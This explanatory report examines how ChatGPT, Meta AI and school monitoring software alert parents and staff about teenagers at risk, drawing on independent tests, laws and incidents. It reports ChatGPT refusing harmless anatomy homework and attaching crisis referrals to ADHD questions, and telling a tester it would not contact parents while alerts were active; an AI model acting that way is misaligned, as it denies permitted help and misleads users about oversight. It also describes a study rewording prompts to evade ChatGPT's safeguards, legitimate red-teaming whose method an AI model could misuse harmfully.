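On ChatGPT, either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation to link accounts, and the other has to accept it. OpenAI lets a teenager link to only one parent or guardian, so if the parents live apart, one of them gets no alerts. On Instagram, both parent and teenager must agree to supervision before the parent can get alerts, according to International Business Times' *Instagram Suicide Search Alerts*. Both processes take more effort than replying "START" to a school's text, which only about one Washington parent in nine did. They also let the teenager refuse. If a teenager later unlinks a ChatGPT account, OpenAI tells the parent, who then has a good reason to ask why.

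| | ChatGPT | Instagram searches | Meta AI chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious self-harm concern, signs of disordered eating, or an account closed over violence | Several attempted searches for suicide or self-harm terms in a short time | A chat suggesting that the teenager may be at risk of suicide or self-harm |
| Human review | Trained reviewers, though the process for closed accounts may differ | None described | Staff check every flagged chat |
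| Channel | Email, text message or push notification | Email, text message or WhatsApp, plus a notification in the app | Instagram's supervision tools |
| What the parent sees | The type of concern, any account closure, and support resources where available | That the teenager repeatedly tried such searches, with optional expert advice | That the chat raised a concern, with expert advice |

ChatGPT's alerts are on by default once parent and teen accounts are linked. The first alerts, in September 2025, covered self-harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced alerts for accounts closed over violent threats or acts. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which launched protections and study tools for users under 18, announced alerts for eating disorders. According to Common Sense Media, those alerts did not start until 10 September.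 A parent who read the August announcement could have spent three weeks taking the lack of alerts as a sign that their child had no eating problem. The eating disorder alerts still cover only ordinary chats, not the product's other tools, ChatGPT Work and Codex.

Meta's search alerts reached supervising parents worldwide in August 2026. Its alerts about chats with Meta AI began on 16 July in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). Meta promised to extend them everywhere by the end of the year.

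Neither company shows parents the conversation. Meta does let supervising parents look up the general topics of a teenager's chats, such as academics, according to its *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. ChatGPT's parental controls give parents nothing to look at between alerts. Meta's topics probably won't help much with a crisis, though, because Meta has trained its chatbot not to engage with teenagers on suicide or eating disorders.

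### One search or several

OpenAI says it would rather send an occasional false alarm than stay silent, while Meta says it waits for a few searches before alerting parents because needless notifications could make its alerts "less useful overall".

In practice they are closer than that suggests, since Meta also says it errs on the side of caution. It probably requires more than one search because a single search reveals so little. A boy who types "suicide" once may be worried about a friend or writing an essay. If he tries three more times after Instagram has blocked the first search and shown him a helpline, the essay becomes a less likely explanation. A chat contains more context, so Meta will alert a parent to a clear reference to self-harm even if it is subtle. Because Meta waits for repeated searches, a teenager who searches only once triggers no alert. Meta has not said how many searches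 it requires, or within how many minutes, so parents can't tell how much the absence of an alert should reassure them.

When OpenAI added alerts about violence in July 2026, it wrote that they were not meant to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger, or abstract questions. That list is useful to parents as well as reviewers. OpenAI could send parents a similar list of common false triggers for self-harm alerts on the day they link accounts.

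In *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), Meta promises a manual check of every flagged chat "as we continue to improve our detection", which leaves room to drop the check later. If Meta did so, more of its alerts might be false, and parents couldn't tell from the alert itself. A company that changes its alert threshold or review process should tell the people who rely on its alerts.

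Both companies are also working on ways to contact emergency services without going through the parent. In 2025, OpenAI was considering doing this when there was an imminent threat to life and it could not reach a parent. Meta already contacts emergency services about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and did so more than 19,000 times in the year before its July announcement. It is extending the practice to chats.

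### What the law asks for

State chatbot laws mostly cover what a company must do for the user. California's *CA SB243* requires companies that offer a companion chatbot, one built for something like a personal relationship, to have a protocol on suicide and self-harm and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line. New York has required companies to detect such thoughts and refer users to crisis services since November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Twelve states passed companion chatbot laws in 2026, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes crisis rules that also direct users to resources.

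Such rules require showing the teenager a phone number, but not messaging a parent. The alerts that OpenAI and Meta send therefore appear to go beyond what these crisis rules require. The Colorado General Assembly has considered a bill that comes closer to involving parents. It would require tools that let a minor or parent manage the minor's privacy and account settings, though these tools are not alerts.

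Chatbot law could change quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced by state legislators in 2026. In September, California's governor signed more bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that a federal proposal would have Congress make parenting choices for families.

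If legislators require parent alerts, the penalties will influence the threshold for sending them. A company that is fined for every missed crisis but not for false alarms will send many false alarms. Lawmakers could balance this by making companies publish how often their alerts are wrong. California will require annual reports to a state suicide prevention office from July 2027, according to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), and those reports could include the figures.

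### A dozen teenagers in crisis and no alert

Common Sense Media typed more than 4,000 prompts into ChatGPT between 13 July and 28 September 2026, about half before ChatGPT for Teens launched and half after. Among other things, it tried to find out how much a teenager has to disclose before a parent gets an alert.

Testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, registered them to teenagers, and linked each one to a parent's account before starting any conversations. They divided the accounts among four fictional teenagers. Amara, 14, lived with an abusive father and asked for a plan to end her life. Priya, 13, asked how to injure herself more seriously and then disguised the question as one about cooking. Vivian, 17, was restricting her food and had felt faint after practice. Elise, 16, had been purging for a year and hiding it from her family.

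Each character talked for a fixed time on each account: under five minutes, 15, 30 or 45 minutes, or, for two of the characters, an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures, usually from the first few exchanges. No parent account received an alert, either within OpenAI's one-hour target or later.

Common Sense Media compares ChatGPT's response with that of mental health apps designed for teenagers, where similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair, because ChatGPT serves more than a billion people and is mostly used for other things, but it shows that a service can reach a parent that fast.

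The testers received alerts only during longer testing, when they used the same accounts for a wide range of mental health problems:

| | Before the teen mode launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Registered to a 13-year-old | Another account registered to a 13-year-old |
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists judged to warrant a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 2 | 2 |
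| Subject | Suicide and self-harm, both times | Suicide and self-harm once, disordered eating once |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

Neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation. OpenAI did not repeat them, although the testers kept typing about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

The alerts seem to have become faster, but four alerts are too few to be sure. The three-day figure is also hard to interpret because the testers measured it from the first serious disclosure, while the alert may have been a response to something they typed much later. In that case, the reviewers may have worked quickly, but the system would have failed to flag the earlier messages. The delay would be just as bad for a parent, but OpenAI would need to fix a different part of the system.

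### The argument over three hours

OpenAI mainly objects to the timing of the tests. It told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company said that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate. It made much the same point to the news site Axios (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*).

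The testers could not easily have known about the wait. An earlier OpenAI help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, explained the alert process step by step but did not mention the wait. The current page says it "may take up to a few hours" before alerts can be sent. Common Sense Media rechecked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for more. It stood by its interpretation.

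The strength of this evidence depends on the number of accounts in each group, which Common Sense Media's reply does not give. Suppose the system normally catches half of such conversations. If five accounts had been linked for long enough, the chance of getting no alerts from any of them would be only about 3 percent, so the lack of alerts would be strong evidence of a fault. With only two accounts, the chance would be 25 percent, and the evidence would be weak.

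Vivian's and Elise's conversations were about eating, and alerts for that topic launched on 10 September. Any conversations before then could not have triggered an alert, however long the accounts had been linked.

Even if OpenAI is right, the wait is a problem for families. Some parents link accounts because something frightened them that evening, and they would reasonably assume that alerts work as soon as the teenager accepts. The linking screen could show when alerts will start.

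Funding probably doesn't explain the harsh verdict, since it would give the testers a reason to go easy on ChatGPT. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, and *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the official edition of these findings from its testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, discloses funding from makers of products it evaluates. The testers also showed OpenAI a draft and made corrections. However, they couldn't control changes to the underlying model between July and September, so they can't attribute every difference to the new teen mode.

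### Why two alerts in 990 prompts is not a detection rate

Dividing alerts by prompts gives 0.2 percent before the launch and 0.4 percent after it. These rates don't show that ChatGPT misses more than 99 percent of crises, or that it became twice as good at catching them.

This test can't provide a detection rate because it doesn't establish how many cases the system should have caught. All 990 prompts came from one account, and they covered 13 clinical conditions, including some, such as psychosis, that are not on OpenAI's list of reasons to alert a parent. The psychiatrists had decided that the 541 serious prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number. That is a much lower bar than contacting the family, and no parent would want a separate email for each of those prompts.

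When counted by account instead of by prompt, the detection rate was 100 percent for long-running accounts, since both eventually produced alerts, and zero for new ones. With so few accounts, neither rate is a reliable guide to what would happen with other teenagers. A proper estimate would need a few hundred separate accounts, linked for at least a day, each with one invented teenager and one crisis. It would also need accounts for teenagers who were safe but wrote about *Hamlet* or sad songs, because the tests did not measure false alarms.

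### Does an alert depend on the account's history?

Common Sense Media concluded that alerts appear to depend on accumulated history rather than the seriousness of a single disclosure. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months and then writes about suicide for the first time might be no better protected than the new accounts were. The test results fit this explanation, but they also fit others, and nobody outside OpenAI has seen the rule for sending alerts.

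The accounts that produced alerts differed in several ways besides history from those that produced none. They had been in use for longer, so the three-hour wait did not stop them from producing alerts. The later alerts came from a paid account, while the new accounts were free. The long-running accounts also had far more chances to trigger an alert.

That last difference could explain the results on its own. Suppose a system has no memory, and each serious prompt has a 0.5 percent chance of leading to an alert. An account with 541 such prompts would have a 93 percent chance of getting at least one alert. A new account with 20 serious prompts would have a less than 10 percent chance, and there would be about a 30 percent chance that none of a dozen such accounts would get an alert. This system would protect children very poorly, but its alerts would not depend on an account's history.

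The dates also count slightly against the theory. Common Sense Media says the accounts that produced the later alerts had been through weeks of testing. But testing after the launch began on 25 August and the suicide alert arrived on 28 August, so the account that produced it had only days of history unless the testers had been using it before the launch.

Testers could check whether an account's history affects alerts by comparing three groups of accounts. For a month, they would use one group for homework, use another to talk about distress, and leave the third unused. They would link all the accounts to parent accounts on the same day, then hold the same crisis conversation on each. If only the group used to talk about distress produced alerts, history would be the likely cause.

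### What the teenager hears

An alert to a parent also affects the teenager, who may not have known that one was possible. On an account with parent alerts switched on, ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it was nonjudgemental and would not contact parents. OpenAI, not the chatbot, sends the email, but a 16-year-old is unlikely to make that distinction and would feel lied to, with some justification. Meta handled this better by telling both teenagers and parents about its search alerts before introducing them.

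If no alert reaches the parent, the advice in the chat may be the teenager's best protection. After the launch, ChatGPT urged the teenager to involve a trusted adult in 94 percent of replies to the 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, up from 87 percent. But the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent, and about a quarter offered no hotline, professional or medical resource. OpenAI replied that its larger dataset showed hotlines appearing more often for users under 18 over the same period. Both findings could be true because the testers' prompts were not a sample of what teenagers write.

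ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about ADHD, where the clinicians thought none was necessary. Common Sense Media worries that teenagers who keep seeing needless referrals will stop reading them before one matters, so alert fatigue may affect teenagers as well as parents.

Some teenagers have no parent alerts because ChatGPT treats them as adults. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, mentioning middle school and saying they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never moved the accounts into teen mode. OpenAI says its age prediction can take up to two weeks, so a seven-day test can't prove that it fails. But two weeks is a long time for a child in trouble, and even in teen mode, parents get no alerts until they link an account.

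### Testing seven kinds of risk

Common Sense Media's dedicated test focused on subjects that OpenAI has promised to cover. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, published by Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues in January 2026, covers a wider range: physical harm, pornography, health advice, privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware.

The researchers first had Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write opening messages in the style of children of different ages, with cover stories such as homework or "I'm scared". Software sent these to ChatGPT's model and reworded them until it got an inappropriate answer or had failed 15 times. People then typed the resulting prompts into the ordinary ChatGPT website through a child's account, while the researchers watched the linked parent's email inbox.

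Prompts about physical harm produced the most alerts. Prompts about pornography and some health questions produced them intermittently, and prompts about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware produced none. OpenAI's published triggers do not include pornography, so a parent could not have predicted those alerts from the policy. The company may have had triggers that it did not disclose, or the prompts may have touched on something else.

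The study measured alerts per session, which is closer to what a family experiences than alerts per prompt. However, the researchers checked only email for alerts, although OpenAI also sends them by text and push notification, and they acknowledge that a missing alert could be due to a delivery problem. They also ran their tests before OpenAI added alerts for eating disorders and violence.

The most serious limitation is that the children were simulated. Nobody checked the prompts with specialists in child development or against real children's messages. A real 13-year-old misspells words, changes the subject and may hint at something for a week before saying it. AI-written messages are probably more coherent, which would make a crisis easier to detect. But software had also reworded these prompts to get past ChatGPT's defences, which might have made a crisis harder to detect. It isn't possible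 to tell which effect was larger. Common Sense Media's testers also worked from invented characters, so their results may have a similar weakness.

Ersoz and colleagues recommend alerts for more categories, or at least letting parents choose the categories. They also found that ChatGPT often refused harmless questions, such as anatomy homework, and suggest telling parents about those refusals in summaries. But more categories would bring more alerts, and parents who repeatedly get emails about blocked biology questions may stop opening them. Anything that can wait would be better in a monthly summary.

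### Reading the alert as a parent

Common Sense Media published the opening lines of both later emails, which name the type of concern but hedge it with "may be". Meta has described its search alert without publishing the full text. A parent needs four things from any of these messages:

| | ChatGPT's self-harm alert | Instagram's search alert |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Does not separate a plan for tonight from a passing remark | Repeated attempts suggest some persistence |
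| Evidence | One prompt, not quoted | Several searches for a named kind of term |
| Time | "Recently" | A "short period", with no time in Meta's description |
| Next step | Support resources, where available | An option to open expert advice |

Instagram's message has the clear advantage of reporting what the teenager did. An alert that a boy repeatedly searched for terms about suicide is almost certainly true, even if he turns out to be safe. His father may conclude that he worried needlessly, but he won't conclude that Instagram made something up. ChatGPT's "may be related to" is an interpretation, and a father who decides it was wrong has less reason to believe the next alert.

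ChatGPT's wording also understates what OpenAI knows. OpenAI says it sends an email about self-harm only after a specially trained reviewer has found a serious concern. That is valuable evidence, and OpenAI could share it with parents without revealing any of the conversation, but "may be related to suicide or self-harm" could equally describe a keyword match that no human had looked at.

Adding the time would reduce the teenager's privacy very little. A mother who knows that her son wrote the message at 2 a.m. and has since eaten breakfast and gone to school is in a different position from one whose son wrote it five minutes ago. Common Sense Media asks OpenAI for the time and for more detail about the conversation. Ramalingam, the founder of Moonshot, which works to prevent online violence and advised OpenAI on its alerts, similarly describes an alert as a first step that needs "a route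 to more context". OpenAI does not provide the transcript, and there are good reasons not to, but a reviewer could add a sentence on whether the teenager had mentioned a plan.

OpenAI's help page tells parents to ask whether their teenager is safe right now, listen without judgement, help the teenager reach someone they trust or a helpline, and call emergency services if the danger is immediate. These instructions belong at the top of the email, since a frightened parent may not look for a help page. A better message might read: "At 3:12 p.m. today, Ella wrote about ending her life. A trained reviewer read the message and is seriously concerned. Please ask her now whether she is safe."

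Sending only one alert creates a different risk. Suppose Ella tells her mother that she was joking, and the next day she writes to ChatGPT about suicide again. If no second email comes, her mother may conclude that Ella really was joking. Emailing her after every message would soon wear her out, but OpenAI could send an update when the danger seems to have grown or when the subject returns after a week without any mention of it. The update should make clear that it concerns something new.

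### Figures that only the companies have

Neither OpenAI nor Meta has published how many of its parent alerts are false, how many parents open them, or what parents do next. Common Sense Media complained in October 2026 that OpenAI had released no safety data on individual features that parents or schools could use to check its claims. Meta's figure of 19,000 emergency referrals shows how many messages were sent, but not how many people were in danger.

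OpenAI and Meta could easily produce some of the missing figures. Both have people review the chats that their detectors flag, so each could report the share of flagged chats that its reviewers reject. That would show how accurate the detector is, but not how accurate the alerts are after review. OpenAI could also publish the typical time between a message and an alert, and how many teenagers unlink their accounts within a month of an alert.

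Finding out whether an alert was right is harder, because the company has to learn that from the family. It could ask the parent a week later whether the concern was real and whether the alert helped. Many parents wouldn't reply and some would be mistaken, but even a rough estimate of how often alerts are right would give parents more information than they have now.

The companies could also test which wording works. OpenAI could add the time of the conversation to a random half of its alerts, then compare how quickly parents open each version and whether they later say they knew what to do. Outside testers can't run that experiment because the teenagers in their tests are invented, so no parent in the tests has a real child to worry about.

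## School monitoring systems: alert records and incidents

American public schools must release many of their records on request, so reporters have learned more about school alerts than about OpenAI's or Meta's. In March 2025, The Associated Press and The Seattle Times published an investigation of software that monitors students' school accounts, and the AP published another that August.

### From a student's screen to a principal's phone

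*‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes Gaggle, the most widely documented of these products. Gaggle monitors about six million students in roughly 1,500 districts. At all hours, its software scans what students write or search for on a school laptop, or on any device while they are logged into a school account. When it finds a possible sign of self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers, who alert the school if they agree it might be serious. If the danger seems imminent, they phone the school, and if nobody answers, they may ask the police to check on the student.

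Competing products also grade their alerts. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* explains that GoGuardian Beacon sends different types of alert depending on how urgent the situation seems. Lightspeed Alert has "High" and "Imminent" levels, and one district's written rules, BPS101's *7:190-AP8 Lightspeed Alert Response Procedure*, assign the work for each. Staff therefore don't have to decide who is responsible when an alert arrives at night. The principal or a deputy must review a High alert by the end of the school day, then close it if it is harmless or pass it to student services. The technology department keeps the system running but takes no part in safety decisions.

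Many school monitoring companies may have no human reviewers. UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7* describes an analysis of 14 companies' websites. Twelve companies monitored students around the clock and ten used AI to flag content, but only six advertised human review teams, though some of the others may employ reviewers without mentioning it.

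### Lawrence's first month

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, switched on Gaggle on 20 November 2023. In roughly the first month, the system made 408 detections and sent staff 188 alerts, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. The district later supplied Gaggle's definitions of the two higher levels in response to a public records request by Budington (*Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*).

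| Level | What it covers | What staff received | Alerts in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | Minor offences such as swearing | Nothing, though Gaggle kept a record | None |
| Questionable content | Causes for concern without an immediate threat, including some references to suicide | A non-urgent alert | About 179 |
| Potential student situation | Signs of an imminent threat, such as suicide or violence | A phone call, a text and an email | 9 |

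Grading the detections spared staff as many as 220 interruptions, but the remaining alerts still overwhelmed them. Many had expected few alerts. The district had put mental health staff on the contact lists without inviting them to the training day, so some began getting alerts without knowing what they were or how to respond. Non-urgent alerts also arrived during evenings and weekends. On 11 December the superintendent, Lewis, apologised to staff and said some notifications could wait until the next workday.

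The levels changed how prominently alerts were delivered, but not when. Holding back all non-urgent alerts would be risky because Gaggle's middle level includes references to suicide and self-harm without evidence of an imminent threat. If a student wrote on a Friday evening that life wasn't worth living, the alert could then wait until Monday. A safer rule would hold alerts about violent short stories until morning but have someone on duty read anything about suicide the same night.

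Staff who did read an urgent alert could not always act on it. Kansas law requires schools to get a parent's consent before evaluating a student's mental health, and Gordon-Ross, a board member, said the mental health teams could do little until they had talked to the parents. An alert could include the parents' phone numbers and a reminder to call them first.

The district defended Gaggle by comparing it with the old keyword filter, which was still running and had produced 546,572 hits since the launch. Reading them at ten seconds each would take more than 1,500 hours. Gaggle clearly created far less work, but the comparison doesn't show how many students in trouble had triggered the half a million hits that Gaggle did not flag.

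### Ten months of alerts

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) gives the fullest count of Gaggle alerts in the Lawrence school district. Over ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. Homework caused more than 200 of these false alarms, about a quarter. One student said the system had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

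Staff therefore found an issue worth their attention in more than a third of the alerts, about three times the 12 percent in the earlier example of teenagers in danger. But these issues could be much less serious than a teenager in danger. Only 5 percent of alerts in the first month were categorized as urgent. At that rate, 1,200 alerts would have included about 60 urgent ones, which fits the officials' statement that Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

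Staff judgements are also an imperfect measure, because a student in danger can persuade a principal or a parent that nothing is wrong. The district told Budington that it had no audits of how well the software worked. Its only relevant record was a count of the alerts it had received in each category.

Human reviewers had apparently looked at these alerts, so review did not keep most nonissues from reaching the schools. That is understandable, because a Gaggle employee reading a paragraph about suicide doesn't know that the English class is studying *Hamlet*. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024), which summarises reporting by The New York Times, mentions a Missouri administrator who arrived at work to 26 alerts from students researching suicide for a class. Schools could tell the reviewers about such assignments in advance, and the software could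 group the resulting alerts into one message. Someone would still have to skim all 26 alerts, because one of the students might have been writing about herself.

Lawrence adjusted the software's settings to reduce false alerts, and by July 2024 a board member said that staff had corrected the notification process, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school board approves renewal of Gaggle software* (2024). The ten-month average was about 120 alerts a month, compared with 188 in the first month. The changes may have helped, but the ten months probably included some school holidays, when students write less on their accounts.

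The district later let its Gaggle contract lapse and bought a different product. A district-level team now manages the alerts and coordinates with schools, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025). A central team could spare principals many alerts and would learn from seeing all of them, but it would know individual students less well. In 2026, a federal judge ruled that the district had failed to respond properly to students' requests for records about the switch, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*.

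### Comparing districts

| District | Period | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 alerts |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 alerts, 281 of them about suicide |
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 students with at least one alert, about 10 percent of enrolment |
| Polk County, Florida | 4 years | Nearly 500 alerts to the school safety programme |

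These numbers don't show which districts are more dangerous or have better software. Polk County has more than 100,000 students, so its safety programme received about one alert a year for every 800 of them. In Vancouver, one student in ten set off an alert within a year. That gap is surely too large to be explained by how troubled the students are. Polk's officers probably saw only alerts that somebody had already judged serious, and about one in seven of the alerts they received led to an involuntary hospitalisation under Florida's Baker Act.

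That proportion could mean that the alerts were accurate, or that officers were too quick to send children to hospital. A district would need to know what the doctors found to tell which explanation is right. Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the AP that many children remember these examinations as traumatic.

The people who received Vancouver's alerts seem to have had few enough to read each one properly. One counsellor there told Bryan and Lurye that three or four came in a month, and that the district contacted parents immediately in about half of the cases. At the district's arts school, though, Gaggle flagged about a quarter of the students, probably because they wrote more stories and poems. A sophomore was called to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

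Letting staff check the evidence can also expose students' private writing, as happened in Vancouver. Each alert linked to a screenshot, the links had no password, and the district accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. At least six students had potentially been outed to school officials through what they wrote. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It leaves the links open until then because emergency contacts often read alerts on their phones late at night and need to respond quickly. A fingerprint login would protect students better and take staff only a second or two.

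### Who answers at night

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with dozens of school staff, parents and others to examine how schools use this software. According to K-12 Dive, some staff described students at imminent risk whom they had found only because of an alert. Those accounts are the best reason to take the software seriously, although people remember dramatic successes more easily than the students the software missed.

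The researchers were more worried about weekends and holidays. In an essay for Time, they write that many schools automatically send suicide-risk alerts to the local police on those days because no staff are available to review them. This relieves tired principals, but it sends the alerts to uniformed officers who know less about the student. In Missouri, police woke a 16-year-old girl and her family in the middle of the night over a poem.

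Even in the daytime, schools do not always treat an alert as a sign that a student needs help. A teacher told the researchers about a student with a mental health problem who was suspended instead of seeing a counsellor. District Administration reports that RAND advises schools to agree on a consistent response, limit police involvement, and track false positives and disciplinary action.

Schools need staff to respond to alerts. RAND researcher Boudreaux told Bryan and Lurye that extra alerts won't prevent suicides in schools with too few counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as one extra counsellor. Several small districts could share an on-call counsellor who reads the night's alerts and phones the family before anyone calls the police.

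### A joke and a request for help

In August 2023, classmates of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied in a school chat that they would kill all the Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her family, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell without being allowed to speak to her parents. A court then confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychologist to evaluate her.

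The message contained the words of a threat, and a cautious detector should probably flag it, though the girl's mother blamed "stupid technology" that ignored the context. The worst failure came after the alert. A new Tennessee law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left little chance for anyone to read the rest of the conversation first. Gaggle's chief executive, Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended and should have treated the message as "a teachable moment". A more accurate severity label would have made no difference if the school had to call the police whatever the label.

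In the Highline district near Seattle, by contrast, an alert reached somebody who helped. A middle-school student who may have been a trafficking victim used Gaggle to contact a staff member, knowing that the adult would read whatever the software flagged. Enfield, the former superintendent, described this as a way of asking for help. This is one official's recollection, but it shows that students can use monitoring to reach an adult if they know about it and trust the person who reads the alerts.

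In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher promised confidentiality for an assignment on mental health without knowing that the school was testing Gaggle, which then alerted officials to what a student had disclosed. An LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. Most staff had found the software helpful, but in 2023 the board voted to stop using it. In Owasso, a student stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. Students who hold back like this set off fewer alerts, and a district could easily mistake the drop for improvement.

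Monitoring software may also block a student's request for help. *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (Lawrence Journal-World, 2025) reports that students who sued the district claim Gaggle often intercepted messages about mental health before they reached a teacher, counsellor or parent. The district denies violating students' rights, but it had told Budington that Gaggle temporarily blocked the items it flagged, so the students' claim is plausible. Software that flags an email to a counsellor should still deliver it, with the alert attached.

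### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, who was 16, was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after football practice. The school's cameras run Omnilert, software that looks for guns. Omnilert flagged Allen, and the company's own reviewers checked the image and forwarded it, according to The Baltimore Banner. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the order of events after that:

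| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because school is over for the day |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

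Police drew their guns on Allen, handcuffed and searched him, and found the crisp packet. He and three friends have sued the company, the county, and school and police officials, alleging that officers detained all four at gunpoint.

The principal did not know someone had cancelled the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the picture. The cancellation came in another text, which a person zooming in on a phone could overlook. The principal tried to reach the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the grounds.

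The inspector general found that the software had first mistakenly reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, and Omnilert's reviewers did not correct the mistake. The district's reviewers, who were responsible for judging the alert, dismissed it within two minutes. If everyone had understood that the alert was over, Allen would never have known about it. The armed response came 11 minutes after the dismissal because of a failure to communicate the alert's status.

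The principal took the alert seriously, looked at the evidence and tried to check it, which is the opposite of alert fatigue and what designers usually want people to do. But the district had sent the alert to principals only "for awareness purposes", and they were supposed to take any concerns to the central safety office. A picture of a possible gunman outside a school is unsuitable for an awareness-only alert, because anyone who receives it will feel responsible for doing something.

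A second message is a weak way to cancel an alert, because the original still looks urgent to anyone who opens it later. The software could instead change the original so that its link opens the picture with "cancelled", the time and the reviewer's name across it. It could also require each recipient to confirm the cancellation, and phone those who don't. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that the district reconsider how many people receive them. Fifteen people received this alert, ten of them in the police department.

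Training might have helped too. The district said it had trained principals before the system went live, but it had no attendance logs to prove it. It retrained them after the incident. Annual training is unlikely to be enough, since a principal who gets an alarming picture on a Monday evening may not remember a slide from months earlier. The alert itself should include the instruction "do not call the police; the safety office is reviewing this."

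### What human review removed

Baltimore County also has the clearest figures on human review. The company's reviewers removed 96 percent of the objects the software first flagged, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). Of the alerts that went on to the district over two years, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. Together, these figures mean that fewer than four in every 10,000 original flags needed police. Without the first review, district staff would have had about 25 times as many alerts to review.

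Some of the district's alerts showed replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look, so the students' lawsuit goes too far in calling more than 99 percent of them false positives. Still, given that figure, a principal who forwarded an alert straight to the police would rarely have been right to do so.

Human reviewers can't catch what the software fails to flag. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 has sued Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gunman's handgun before the shooting. No court has ruled on the claim. Reviewers who reject 96 percent of the images they see could also start rejecting them out of habit, and the published figures don't show whether they ever dismissed a real gun. Omnilert could test them by occasionally adding a staged image of a real weapon to their queue.

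### Claims of lives saved

Companies and school officials often say that these systems save lives. Gaggle told the Lawrence district about a survey in which educators credited their safety software with preventing a median of one suicide for every 200 students over two years. In a district of 10,000 students, that would be 50 suicides prevented. Roughly one in 10,000 older American teenagers dies by suicide each year, so a district that size would normally expect about two deaths over two years. The educators were probably counting students who got help after an alert, most of whom would have survived without it. Helping those students is still worthwhile, but it is not the same as preventing that many suicides.

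GoGuardian says its software has protected nearly 20,000 students from physical harm since 2020. It also credits the software with reducing student suicides to zero in Neosho, Missouri, which had averaged two a year. At that rate, a year with no suicides would happen by chance about 14 percent of the time. Districts may also be most likely to buy such software after an unusually bad period, when suicides would probably have fallen anyway.

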